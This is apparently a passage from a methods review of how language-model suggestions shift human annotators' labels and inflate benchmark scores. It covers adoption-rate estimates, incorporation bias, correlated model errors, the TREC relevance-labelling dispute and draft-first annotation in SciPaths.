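*The LLM Effect* (Choi et al., 2024) is the most direct test of this effect on experts. Four policy experts assigned topics to the paragraphs of four interview transcripts about AI policy in India. In a Latin square design, each expert worked both with and without model suggestions, and each transcript appeared in both conditions. With suggestions, the experts' speed rose from 96.4 to 225.0 words a minute, and their agreement with the model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% of labels. Adults read ordinary prose at roughly 225 words a minute, so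 the experts can have had little time to weigh up the topics.

These figures give a rough estimate of the adoption rate, the share of items on which an annotator who would have disagreed with the model takes its label instead. If suggestions never push anyone away from the model, then

adoption rate = (assisted agreement − unassisted agreement) / (1 − unassisted agreement) = (0.715 − 0.439) / (1 − 0.439) ≈ 0.49

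On that assumption, the experts chose the model's label in about half of the cases where they would otherwise have chosen a different one. If some suggestions did push experts away from the model's label, the true rate was higher.

The effect is large, but the evidence comes from only four people. The statistical analysis treated each paragraph as an independent observation, although paragraphs labelled by the same expert share that expert's habits, and paragraphs from the same interview share a subject. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in each group and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same group. If four experts each labelled 60 paragraphs and ρ were 0.1 (the 60 and the 0.1 are invented), the divisor would be 6.9, and the 240 paragraphs would carry about as much information as 35 independent ones. A test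 that counted people instead of paragraphs would be weaker still. If suggestions had no effect and each expert was equally likely to move in either direction, all four would move towards the model by chance one time in 16. The experiment is therefore good reason to expect a shift, but it provides little evidence of how large the shift would be with other experts.

Akter and colleagues adapted the same design for the second part of their study, in which the six analysts assigned the 13 final topics to passages from 12 new plans. The analysts agreed with the model 54.6% of the time when they worked alone and 73.4% of the time when they saw its suggestions, which implies an adoption rate of about 41% by the formula above. When warned to treat the suggestions sceptically, they still agreed with the model 71.4% of the time. Agreement among the analysts also rose, from a kappa of 0.57 without suggestions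 to 0.71 with them. All the analysts worked unassisted first and saw the warning last, so some of the increase may reflect growing familiarity with the topics, but familiarity alone doesn't explain why they would choose the model's topics more often.

The study's comparison of topic frequencies seems to contradict this. None of the 13 topics was significantly more or less common in the assisted labels than in the unassisted ones, and Akter and colleagues concluded that the analysts did not rely on the model to a significant degree. But a topic can be equally common in two sets of labels and still be assigned to different passages. Suppose an analyst would assign "attendance" to passages 1, 2 and 3 of a plan, and the model suggests it for passages 3, 4 and 5. If the analyst follows the model, the topic still appears three times, but four passages have different labels. The estimates are also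 imprecise. For academic assessments, the difference was 1.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points.

In another study, the overall mix of labels did change. In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had the same people annotate social media comments about housing, first on their own and later by correcting a language model's labels. In the second round, the annotators agreed with each other much more, and the frequencies and combinations of their labels changed significantly. The model's own labels did not shift in a similar way, which makes it less likely that the comments themselves had changed. The effect also appears in larger experiments with non-experts, such as *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, which had 350 annotators.

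### Whether expertise protects

Expertise should help most with the errors that Beck and colleagues' crowdworkers usually missed, in which a value appears in the document but doesn't fit the definition. Fort and Sagot cite a study of Hindi and Bangla text in which suggestions influenced trained annotators less than untrained ones. In their own experiment, though, the poorer tagger hurt the more skilled annotator and slightly helped the less skilled one, who had more errors for it to correct.

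In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) compared radiologists with different levels of experience. The 27 radiologists assigned a standard diagnostic category to 50 mammograms and were shown suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time and very experienced ones about 82%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to about 20% and 46%, so experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong.

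That group had only five radiologists, and reading a mammogram differs from reading a paper, where the annotator can often point to a sentence that settles the matter. Still, the result is consistent with those for Choi and colleagues' policy experts and Akter and colleagues' analysts, who also moved towards the model. A project that hires experts can expect them to catch more of a model's errors than crowdworkers would, but it can't assume they will label as they would have alone.

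### Studies that found little bias

Several studies from before language models found that suggestions did no harm or even helped. Fort and Sagot report that the team behind the Penn Treebank, a large collection of grammatically labelled English text, found that tagging by hand took twice as long as correcting an automatic tagger's output and produced about 50% more errors. Lingren and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating the impact of pre-annotation on annotation speed and potential bias*, used dictionaries to mark medical terms in clinical trial announcements. This saved 14% to 22% of the time per term, with no significant change in agreement or in the annotators' performance. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* (2021), which describes how identifying details were marked in 2,100 pathology reports, also found that suggestions sped up the work and made little difference to quality.

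Most of these tasks require little judgement. An annotator can usually tell by looking whether a string of characters is a patient's name or a phone number, so a wrong suggestion is easy to recognise. Beck and colleagues point out that studies such as Lingren and colleagues' often measure quality by agreement between annotators, which shared suggestions can inflate.

A recent study of a more ambiguous task seems to offer stronger reassurance. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025) asked 18 volunteers to mark events in surveillance-style videos and label each one as normal or abnormal, among other categories. For half of the videos, they had suggestions from a system that used CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Six people annotated each video, and their combined labels served as the human consensus. Agreement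 with this consensus was 0.64 for assisted labels and 0.63 for unassisted labels, where 1 is perfect agreement. A conference abstract by Gutiérrez and colleagues therefore reports no large overall shift away from human consensus.

The full paper is more cautious, because each annotation was scored against a consensus that included it. Half of the annotations were assisted, so any influence from the model would have moved the consensus too. Suppose three unassisted annotators call an event normal and three assisted ones call it abnormal because of the suggestion. The six are evenly split, so both groups are equally close to the combined result, even though the suggestion changed every assisted label.

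The study also used entropy to measure how varied the labels were. Entropy is higher when annotators spread their answers more evenly. It barely changed for event categories, at 1.17 with suggestions and 1.18 without. But entropy doesn't depend on which label is more common. Two "normal" labels and one "abnormal" give the same value as one "normal" and two "abnormal", so entropy would not reveal a shift between them.

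The record of edits is more informative. The volunteers accepted only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged, relabelled half of them and split or merged 57%, so they were clearly not just approving whatever the model suggested. The number of segments they marked varied more with suggestions than without, so they did not settle on one way to divide a video into events. Their timing did become more uniform. The end times they marked varied 42% less with suggestions, and on average they moved the model's start and end points by little more than a second. This agreement may well be an improvement, since small differences in marked end times are rarely meaningful. The evidence is consistent with little shift in the labels themselves, but with 18 people and no independent consensus, the study can't rule out a shift.

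### When the shift is an improvement

Annotators who take a model's label are sometimes correcting their own mistake. Annotator 2 in Fort and Sagot's experiment rose from 94.1% to 97.1% with the better tagger, which was better than either the person or the tagger managed alone. Whether suggestions help on average depends on four quantities: the model's error rate e, the undercorrection rate U, the overcorrection rate O, and the error rate h of annotators who work alone. If annotators who reject a wrong suggestion always find the right answer, then

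assisted error rate = e × U + (1 − e) × O

Assistance improves accuracy when this is lower than h, which happens when

e < (h − O) / (U − O)

Suppose that h = 11%, the error rate of human-only extraction in Gartlehner and colleagues' study, and that annotators reject 2% of correct suggestions. If they miss half of the wrong ones, as in the census checks, assistance helps as long as the model is wrong less than about 19% of the time. If they miss 69%, as Beck and colleagues' participants did when they had to understand the rules, the limit falls to about 13%. The same model could therefore improve the labels in a field for registration numbers and worsen them in a field that requires interpretation, even if its error rate is the same in both.

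Suggestions can reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones more systematic. Suppose a model with a 10% error rate suggests 1,000 values, and annotators who would have made 110 errors on their own miss half of the model's mistakes. They let 50 errors through and add 18 by changing 2% of the 900 correct suggestions, for a total of 68. But 50 of those 68 are the model's mistakes, and if the model's mistakes follow a pattern, so will these. Lyberg explains that systematic coding errors can seriously distort a table of totals, whereas random ones partly cancel out.

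When the text supports more than one answer, a suggestion can change an annotator's label without correcting it or making it wrong. In the annotations Nishikawa and Koshiba examined, annotators often disagreed about why one paper cited another, and some of those citations probably serve two purposes. If a suggestion leads both annotators to label such a citation "background", neither has made an error, but the final labels no longer show that the citation was ambiguous.

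## What assisted labels do to the scores of models tested on them

If a model suggests "background" for the ImageNet citation when the correct label is "use", and both annotators accept the suggestion, "background" becomes the gold label. A test on these labels then counts the model's mistake as correct and marks any other model that answers "use" as wrong. The score no longer measures how often the model is right, because the model's own suggestions influenced the gold labels.

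### Incorporation bias

Medical researchers know this problem as incorporation bias, which makes a test look more accurate than it is. Suppose a study assesses how well hand x-rays predict which finger fractures will need surgery by comparing the predictions with whether surgeons operated. The surgeons look at the x-rays when they decide, so the x-rays influence the outcome they are meant to predict. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* gives this example and reports the same flaw in three studies of how well police officers recognise drug impairment.

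Cochrane recommends a checklist called QUADAS-2 for judging studies of diagnostic accuracy. (The University of Bristol dates its successor, QUADAS-3, to February 2026.) For one QUADAS-2 question, reviewers must establish whether the people who interpreted the reference standard, the procedure that supplies the true diagnosis, did so "without knowledge of the results of the index test", meaning the test under study. In *Assessing risk of bias and applicability*, Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues (2023) treat incorporation as the extreme form of a wider problem, which is that merely knowing a test's result can sway the person making the diagnosis.

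In a benchmark, the model under test is the index test and the gold labels are the reference standard. If annotators saw the model's suggestions before they decided, the answer to the QUADAS-2 question is no. A test of DeepSeek-V3 on *MuISQA* would be close to the x-ray case, because DeepSeek-V3 wrote the answers and they were kept unless an annotator replaced them. A "no" is a warning, and the reviewer still has to judge how much the suggestions could have influenced the labels. Reitsma and colleagues expect more influence when the reference standard depends on subjective judgment, as citation labels do.

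Independent labels can contain errors and still be useful. Annotators' own mistakes usually make a model's score too low, because the model loses credit for right answers, while accepting the model's mistakes makes its score too high.

### The size of the inflation

Suppose a model matches independent gold labels on a share a of the items. Annotators who see its suggestions adopt its label on a share s of the rest, and the suggestions never push anyone away from the model's label. Then

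measured accuracy = a + (1 − a) × s

With 100 citations, a = 0.60 and s = 0.25, the model matches the independent labels on 60 citations. Annotators adopt its label on 10 of the other 40, which raises its score from 60% to 70% without any change in its answers.

The effect of assisted labels on a model's score follows from rearranging the adoption-rate formula in the previous section. The model would have scored 71.5% accuracy on a benchmark built from the assisted labels of Choi and colleagues' policy experts, compared with 43.9% on their unassisted labels.

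Better models gain fewer points, but for a given s the measured error rate, (1 − a) × (1 − s), falls by the same proportion for every model. If s is 0.25, a quarter of a model's errors are not counted, so a model that is right 96% of the time would score 97%. That one-point gain matters because the best models on a benchmark are often no further apart.

The formula gives the size of the change in score, but the whole change is error only if the unassisted labels were right. Suppose that on four of the ten changed citations, the annotator working alone would have been wrong and the model was right. If all the other labels are correct, the model's true accuracy is 64%, which the assisted labels overstate by six points and the unassisted labels understate by four. Finding out how many changed labels in a particular dataset are corrections and how many are errors requires some unassisted labels,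 which a later section covers.

### An experiment with 410 annotators

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured this kind of inflation in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. Most of them labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, choosing from 20 labels such as "mistrust or skepticism" and "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

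A control group worked without suggestions. Each of the other groups saw labels from a November 2023 version of GPT-4 as a plain list of suggested tags, as the same list with a note that the tags came from AI, or already highlighted on the form. The team repeated the plain list condition with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and again with 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston. Both models are now several generations old.

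The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on each New York excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's. Some of the extra time may have been spent answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were, which the control group didn't get. Annotators with suggestions reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident in their answers, but they did not do significantly better on questions that checked their understanding.

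The assisted annotators also followed the suggestions closely. Majorities in the control group chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 proposed, compared with 81% to 87% in the groups that saw its proposals. By the adoption-rate formula, the assisted majorities accepted at least two-thirds of the proposed labels they would otherwise have left out. Telling annotators that the labels came from AI did not prevent this.

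When the team scored GPT-4 against the control group's labels, its mean F1 was 0.47. Against labels made with its assistance, its mean F1 was 0.79. Llama's likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The models' answers were identical in both tests, so the whole increase came from changes in the gold labels. The increase was largest for some of the labels on which GPT-4 and the control group had agreed least. For a label about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82, but for discussion of the future after the pandemic, it was 0.81 in both tests.

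Assisted labels would also have changed the conclusions of someone studying the conversations. In the control group's labels, 4 of the 200 excerpts gave data as a reason for a decision about vaccination, compared with 19 in the labels made with GPT-4's suggestions listed beside the text.

Some of the increase in F1 from 0.47 to 0.79 may reflect better labels, because people may have overlooked labels that the suggestions helped them notice. The themes were open to interpretation, and crowdworkers in a preliminary exercise had shown low to medium agreement, so neither score is GPT-4's true accuracy. But a developer who had only the assisted labels couldn't tell how often the suggestions had improved them, and would have no reason to doubt the 0.79. The size of the effect may not carry over to experts who record well-defined facts. Choi and colleagues' experts also moved towards the model,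 but a dataset of trial sample sizes would probably show a smaller increase.

### A second model that did not assist

Benchmarks usually compare models, and assisted labels can make two equally good models score differently. In the example with 100 citations, suppose that model A made the suggestions and that every citation is either "background" or "use". Model B had no part in the labelling. Like A, it matches 60 of the independent labels, and it repeats 60% of A's errors.

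Annotators adopted A's wrong label on ten citations. If those ten are typical of A's errors, B gave the same wrong answer on six of them and the right answer on four.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct by the independent labels | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong answers that now count as right | +10 | +6 |
| Right answers that now count as wrong | 0 | −4 |
| Score on the assisted labels | 70 | 62 |

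The assisted labels put A eight points ahead of an equally accurate model. If r is the share of A's errors that B repeats, and a and s still describe A, then

change in B's score = (1 − a) × s × (2r − 1)

false gap = 2 × (1 − a) × s × (1 − r)

A model's score on these labels depends partly on how closely it resembles A, and a model that repeats fewer than half of A's errors loses points. A perfect model repeats none of them and scores 90%, because ten of the gold labels are wrong. The ranking can also reverse. If B were right on 66 citations but still shared 24 errors with A, it would score 68% and rank below a less accurate model.

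But the ten citations may not be typical. Annotators are more likely to accept a plausible mistake than an absurd one, and other models may also be more likely to make plausible mistakes. If so, B would share more than six of the ten and the false gap would be smaller.

Reitsma and colleagues warn of the same distortion in studies that compare two diagnostic tests. If only test A contributes to the diagnosis, the study exaggerates A's accuracy and so misstates the difference between the tests. They add that using both tests in the diagnosis may not make the comparison fair, because one may contribute more than the other. This applies to Karaca and Eravcı's Turkish citations, where GPT and Gemini models helped settle some labels and the team later tested newer models from both families. Each family probably had some advantage over other companies' models, and those advantages may not have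 been equal.

### Why a different assistant is not independent

A project could use one company's model to help annotators and test only models from other companies, a kind of rule that a later section discusses. This removes the largest source of inflation, because the assisting model is no longer tested, but it doesn't make the labels independent of the models that are. In the example, B made no suggestions but still gained two points from errors it shared with A.

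Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara's data suggest that such overlap is common. When they treated GPT-4's labels as the right answers, Llama's mean F1 was 0.62, compared with 0.44 against the unassisted annotators' labels. The two models might both have been right where the annotators were wrong, though, so questions with known answers give clearer evidence.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked a wrong option at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer.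 Models from the same company shared more of their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If more accurate models still share more of their mistakes, today's strongest models share more than these older ones did.

This 60% differs from the one in the example because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas r covers everything A got wrong. Two wrong answers always match when there are only two labels, but with four, B might be wrong on six of the ten changed citations and choose A's label on only 60% of those, or 3.6 on average. It would gain 3.6 points and lose 4 for the citations it had right, leaving it at about 60% while A scored 70%. More categories can therefore widen the false gap between the assistant and its competitors.

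Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, as happens when annotators accept every suggestion. The key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied it, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger models.

Choosing an assistant from another model family helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true-or-false claims. For the comparison of families, they took each model's verdict from its internal activity, using a simple classifier, instead of from the text it wrote. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

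share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

With one type of classifier, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 when the models came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. If each model accepted 10% of false claims, both would accept the same 4.2% of false claims at the higher correlation and 3.3% at the lower one, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. One model would repeat 42% of the other's errors in the first case and 33% in the second.

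The measured benefit of pairing models from different families was smaller still. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the rate was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a project would learn more from measuring how often its assistant and the tested models make the same mistakes than from checking who developed each model.

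A majority vote among several models doesn't solve the problem either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined nine models on 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. The correction that the previous section applied to paragraphs labelled by the same expert gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2, so the panel was equivalent to about two independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. An annotator who saw all nine agree on a wrong answer to one of these items would have had little reason to question it.

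### The dispute over search evaluation

Researchers who evaluate search engines disagree about whether labels from a language model can still rank search systems correctly. They test this mainly on TREC, an annual evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Assessors label how relevant each passage is to a query, and the organisers use these labels to score every search system that takes part.

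*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of producing the labels for the 2024 evaluation. Assessors worked alone on one set of queries. On a second set, they saw only passages that a GPT-4o tool called UMBRELA had not rejected as irrelevant, but they did not see its grades. On a third, they also saw the grades and could change them. In the fourth, UMBRELA produced all the labels itself.

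The study compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of systems two rankings put in opposite order:

τ = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs in opposite order)

The rankings of 77 entries from UMBRELA and from the unassisted assessors had a τ of 0.89, meaning they disagreed on 5.5% of pairs. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that automatic labels could replace manual ones for ranking systems. They also found no obvious benefit from having people edit the automatic labels, since this did not bring the rankings closer to the fully manual ones.

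However, editing did bring the labels closer to UMBRELA's. When the researchers ranked the systems separately for each query, the average τ between the assessors' labels and UMBRELA's was 0.55 for assessors working alone, 0.62 for those who saw the filtered passages, and 0.72 for those who also saw the grades. Each condition used a different set of only about 30 queries, so the queries themselves may explain part of the increase. A project that checked only the final ranking over all queries would have missed the shift, because τ there was 0.89 for unassisted labels and 0.87 for edited ones.

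*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) measured how much GPT-4o's labels shifted those of human judges, who decided whether a cited document supported a statement. The judges' labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time when they started from scratch and 72% when they edited its labels. This implies that they adopted GPT-4o's label in about 36% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it. Some of those changes may have been corrections, because on disputed cases an independent human judge agreed more closely with GPT-4o than with another human.

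The main objection is circularity. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) pointed out early, in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, that a search engine could use the same model that supplies the labels. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues that judging whether a passage is relevant is the same task as searching, so a test with a model's labels measures how closely a system resembles that model. A system better than the model loses points for finding passages that the model wrongly rejected. The same limit holds the perfect model to 90% in the citation example. Soboroff accepts that human labels also impose a limit, but search engines exist to serve people, so human judgement is a reasonable standard.

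Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalysed the TREC results. The overall τ was high partly because any labels would have placed the weak systems near the bottom. Among the 20 best systems, τ was only 0.51, meaning that the two sets of labels ordered about a quarter of pairs differently. One team had deliberately used GPT-4o's relevance judgements to order its results. Its entry ranked 5th by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by the assessors'.

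Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system did something similar. They reordered each system's results by UMBRELA's grades and scored them with those same grades. Among the top five systems, τ fell to −0.40, meaning that UMBRELA's labels and the assessors' ranked seven of the ten pairs in opposite orders. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 by the assessors'.

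This was a worst case, because the systems had the exact labels used in the test. Assessors had judged only 27 queries without assistance, so chance may explain some of the disagreement among the best systems. Reordering by UMBRELA's grades consistently improved the systems' scores on the assessors' labels, so the grades do contain useful information about relevance. Faggioli and colleagues suggest that circularity would matter less if the labelling model were too expensive to run inside a search engine, or had information that the search engine lacked. Soboroff also allows for a labelling model trained on human judgements of the test queries, provided that the systems under test have not seen those judgements.

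Both sides can be right about different uses. Model labels preserved the large differences among 77 varied entries, which may be enough for a team to discard weak designs. They were much less reliable for comparing the best systems, or systems built on the labelling model. Both problems often affect benchmarks for language models, because developers want to compare the strongest models, and one of those models or a closely related one may have helped with the labels.

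Replacing GPT-4o with a newer assistant would not necessarily remove the bias. Upadhyay and colleagues found that UMBRELA was more generous than the assessors. *NormasTCU* (2026), a test of search in Brazilian Portuguese, compared labels from human annotators with labels from models including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek 3.2. Every model labelled fewer documents irrelevant than any human annotator did. Annotators who adopted any of these models' labels would tend to label fewer documents irrelevant too.

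Omissions can distort scores as well. In both assisted conditions at TREC, assessors never saw the passages that UMBRELA had rejected, so a system that found a relevant one among them got no credit. Likewise, if the assisting model leaves the image encoder out of a list of a paper's dependencies and the expert doesn't notice, a later model that correctly lists the encoder will lose precision.

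## Consulting the model only after drafting an answer

The main argument for draft-first review is that an expert who has already written down the image encoder is unlikely to drop it because a model's list omits it. SciPaths, the benchmark of dependency lists from the first section, used this method, and Chamoun and colleagues describe each step in enough detail to examine it.

### The SciPaths task

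A SciPaths item starts from a single contribution, such as a method, dataset or tool, that later papers have built on. The contributions come from machine learning and language-processing papers published between 2023 and 2025. The expert works out what someone would still need to produce the contribution and lists only what is strictly necessary. One paper can require several lists. For example, the paper that introduced the image assistant also released a dataset for training such assistants, and the two depend on different earlier work.

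For each item on the list, the expert names an earlier paper or resource that supplies it, or marks it as unmapped if no single source does. The expert also assigns one of seven roles, such as "training data" or "core method", copies a supporting passage from the paper and explains why the item was necessary. The finished record is a pathway. Five machine learning researchers produced the benchmark's 262 gold pathways. Each pathway takes 45 to 60 minutes, so a single pass through all of them takes about 200 to 260 hours, which would explain why the team wanted help.

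Annotators who used a model first read the paper and drafted their own list. They could then ask the model to clarify details of the paper, look for plausible items that the draft had left out, compare alternative wordings or help phrase the reasons. After that, they finalised the record themselves. Chamoun and colleagues reserved four kinds of decision for the expert:

1. which contributions deserve a pathway;
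2. which items meet the test of necessity;
3. whether to link an item to earlier work or mark it as unmapped;
4. which passages and reasons support each decision.

They allowed this optional help throughout the project after a pilot, which the next section examines, found similar agreement with and without it.

A model had already influenced the choice of contributions before anyone wrote a draft. To find contributions that later work had reused, the team ran an automatic classifier over citations and had a language model discard the false positives. The guidelines also warn annotators about "hallucinated cluster summaries" in the evidence of reuse. Drafting first therefore did less to protect this choice than to protect the lists of dependencies.

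### What the draft protects

Drafting an answer first keeps the model from setting the length and direction of the expert's search. Two analysts in Akter and colleagues' study saw a model's list of eight topics and then listed eight themselves. If they had written their own lists before seeing the model's, it could not have influenced those first lists. Saving the draft also preserves a record of what the expert thought before seeing any suggestions.

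Drafting first doesn't guarantee a careful draft, though. An annotator who expects a model to look for omissions may stop searching sooner than one who works alone. The annotator may also still abandon a good answer after consulting the model. Drafting first limits the time saved, because the expert still does all the reading and makes every decision once without help. Chamoun and colleagues found the models most useful for checking drafts and phrasing reasons, which are a small part of the work.

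### Experiments on order

The most relevant experiment with experts comes from radiology, though it tested an image classifier rather than a language model. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the classifier's output alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional answers before viewing the output, and could then revise them.

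When the tool flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing the flag. Nearly all the difference came from less urgent findings. For findings that need immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. The evidence for the overall difference is modest (p = 0.07) because there were so few radiologists.

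The radiologists who answered first hardly ever changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 provisional answers, a number equal to about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the tool. This protected them from the tool's mistakes, but also from its corrections. The tool was right about 94% of findings and their final answers about 90%, and the two matched on 89%. Each finding is either present or absent, so wherever the two differed, exactly one was right:

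tool right, radiologist wrong + tool wrong, radiologist right = 11%

tool right, radiologist wrong − tool wrong, radiologist right = 94% − 90% = 4%

The tool was therefore right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements (about 7.5 of the 11 percentage points). A clinic would want its radiologists to reconsider more of those cases. But a team building labels to test the tool might prefer the radiologists' own errors, because those errors don't raise the tool's score.

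Answering first did not noticeably slow the work. The two groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per X-ray, but individual speeds varied so much that the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accept advice. The 199 online participants they analysed looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong a quarter of the time. In one design, participants answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

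When the AI was wrong, participants picked the right ingredient to replace only 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately. The three designs raised this to 27%, still well below the 49% achieved without AI. Over all questions, however, accuracy was almost the same, at 57% with the three designs and 56% with immediate suggestions. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, these figures imply that accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%. As in the radiology study, people who followed less of the bad advice also missed some of the good advice. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than simply having to ask for the suggestion.

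In a more recent trial of a language model, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 physicians written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4, a model now several generations old. Physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the model. The three-point difference between the groups' overall scores was not statistically significant (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), but the group that saw the model first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. The physicians who answered first were more willing to revise than the radiologists had been. After they consulted the model, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

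In the trial, physicians who went first also pasted their diagnoses into the chat along with the case, and the model's answers often repeated them, although it was supposed to analyse the case independently. This could not happen in the older experiments, because their tools never received the person's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them and 3% of the time when it had not. If an annotator gives a model a draft, the model's agreement may therefore be weak evidence that the draft is right. It is safer to have the model write its own list in a new session and then compare the two lists.

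Drafting first also requires enough time to be useful. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people read a set of conflicting documents and wrote a reasoned decision. Given 30 minutes, those who started without a language model wrote better essays than those who had one from the beginning, but given 10 minutes, they wrote worse ones. Participants' assessments of their own thinking barely differed between conditions, so they would have been poor judges of which order suited them. The task rewarded well-supported arguments instead of a single correct label, but like dependency annotation, it required people to combine evidence from across a text. A project that asks for a draft but allows only a few minutes to write it may lose the benefit of early access to the model without gaining the benefit of independent work.

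None of these experiments measured expert annotation of scientific papers. Together they give fairly good reason to expect that experts who draft first will follow a model less, but much weaker reason to expect that their labels will be more accurate. The effect on accuracy depends on how often the model is right when it disagrees with the expert.

### Asking the model to explain the paper

Asking a model to clarify a paper can mislead even an annotator who has already read it, because the answer is often a summary, and a summary can change what the paper claims. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they came from. The study looked for three kinds of broadening: turning a result about particular people into a general statement, moving a finding from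 the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation.

One abstract reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for these patients. The summary left out the doses, the duration and the comparison with placebo, all of which an annotator might need to record.

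GPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt, while the Claude models' conclusions did not differ significantly in breadth from those of the original abstracts. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. *Generics in science communication* (2026) raises the possibility that models broaden conclusions because they overrate the credibility of general statements. The measure is strict, since it counts a change from "was" to "is", which will rarely alter a label. Peters and Chin-Yee tested their newest models in March 2025.

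Current models make a related mistake that matters more for dependency lists. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked systems including GPT-6 Astra whether anyone had already studied the questions behind 40 newly accepted papers. The systems claimed 43 times that a cited paper answered the question or came within one major element of doing so, and 34 of those claims were wrong. An annotator who trusted such a claim might link a dependency to a paper that doesn't supply it, when the right answer is "unmapped".

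The same models rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims when asked to check the cited papers separately. In a larger test, separate checks rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. Annotators can therefore ask a narrow question about one paper, such as whether it provides an image encoder whose output lines up with text, instead of asking for an account of the earlier work. They should also read the passage the answer is based on, because a separate check by the same model is still model output, and such checks missed about one wrong claim in eight in the larger test.

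### Having the model word the reason

Rewording can broaden a claim in the same way. In one example from Peters and Chin-Yee, an abstract concludes that an operation on blocked leg arteries "was safe and could be performed successfully" in certain patients. DeepSeek's summary calls it a safe and effective treatment option, which changes a claim that surgeons could carry out the operation into a claim that it works.

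When a model rewords a SciPaths reason, it may supply the judgement reserved for the expert. Suppose an annotator notes, "They start from an image encoder that was already trained to match text", and asks for a clearer version. The model might write, "Without an encoder already trained to match text, the assistant could not have interpreted images." This reads better and is the kind of reason the guidelines ask for, but it says that the researchers needed the encoder, whereas the note recorded only that they used it. If the annotator never considered whether another encoder would have worked, the polished reason hides a gap that a colleague would have seen in the rough note.

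The annotator can avoid this by writing the claim of necessity in the first draft and letting the model change only its grammar and length. Keeping that draft with the final version makes any addition easy to find. The wording also matters for evaluation, because Chamoun and colleagues compare models' reasons with the experts'. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reason matched the expert's for 75.1% of the dependencies it had correctly identified. If a model supplied part of an expert's reason, a match is weaker evidence that the tested model understood the dependency.

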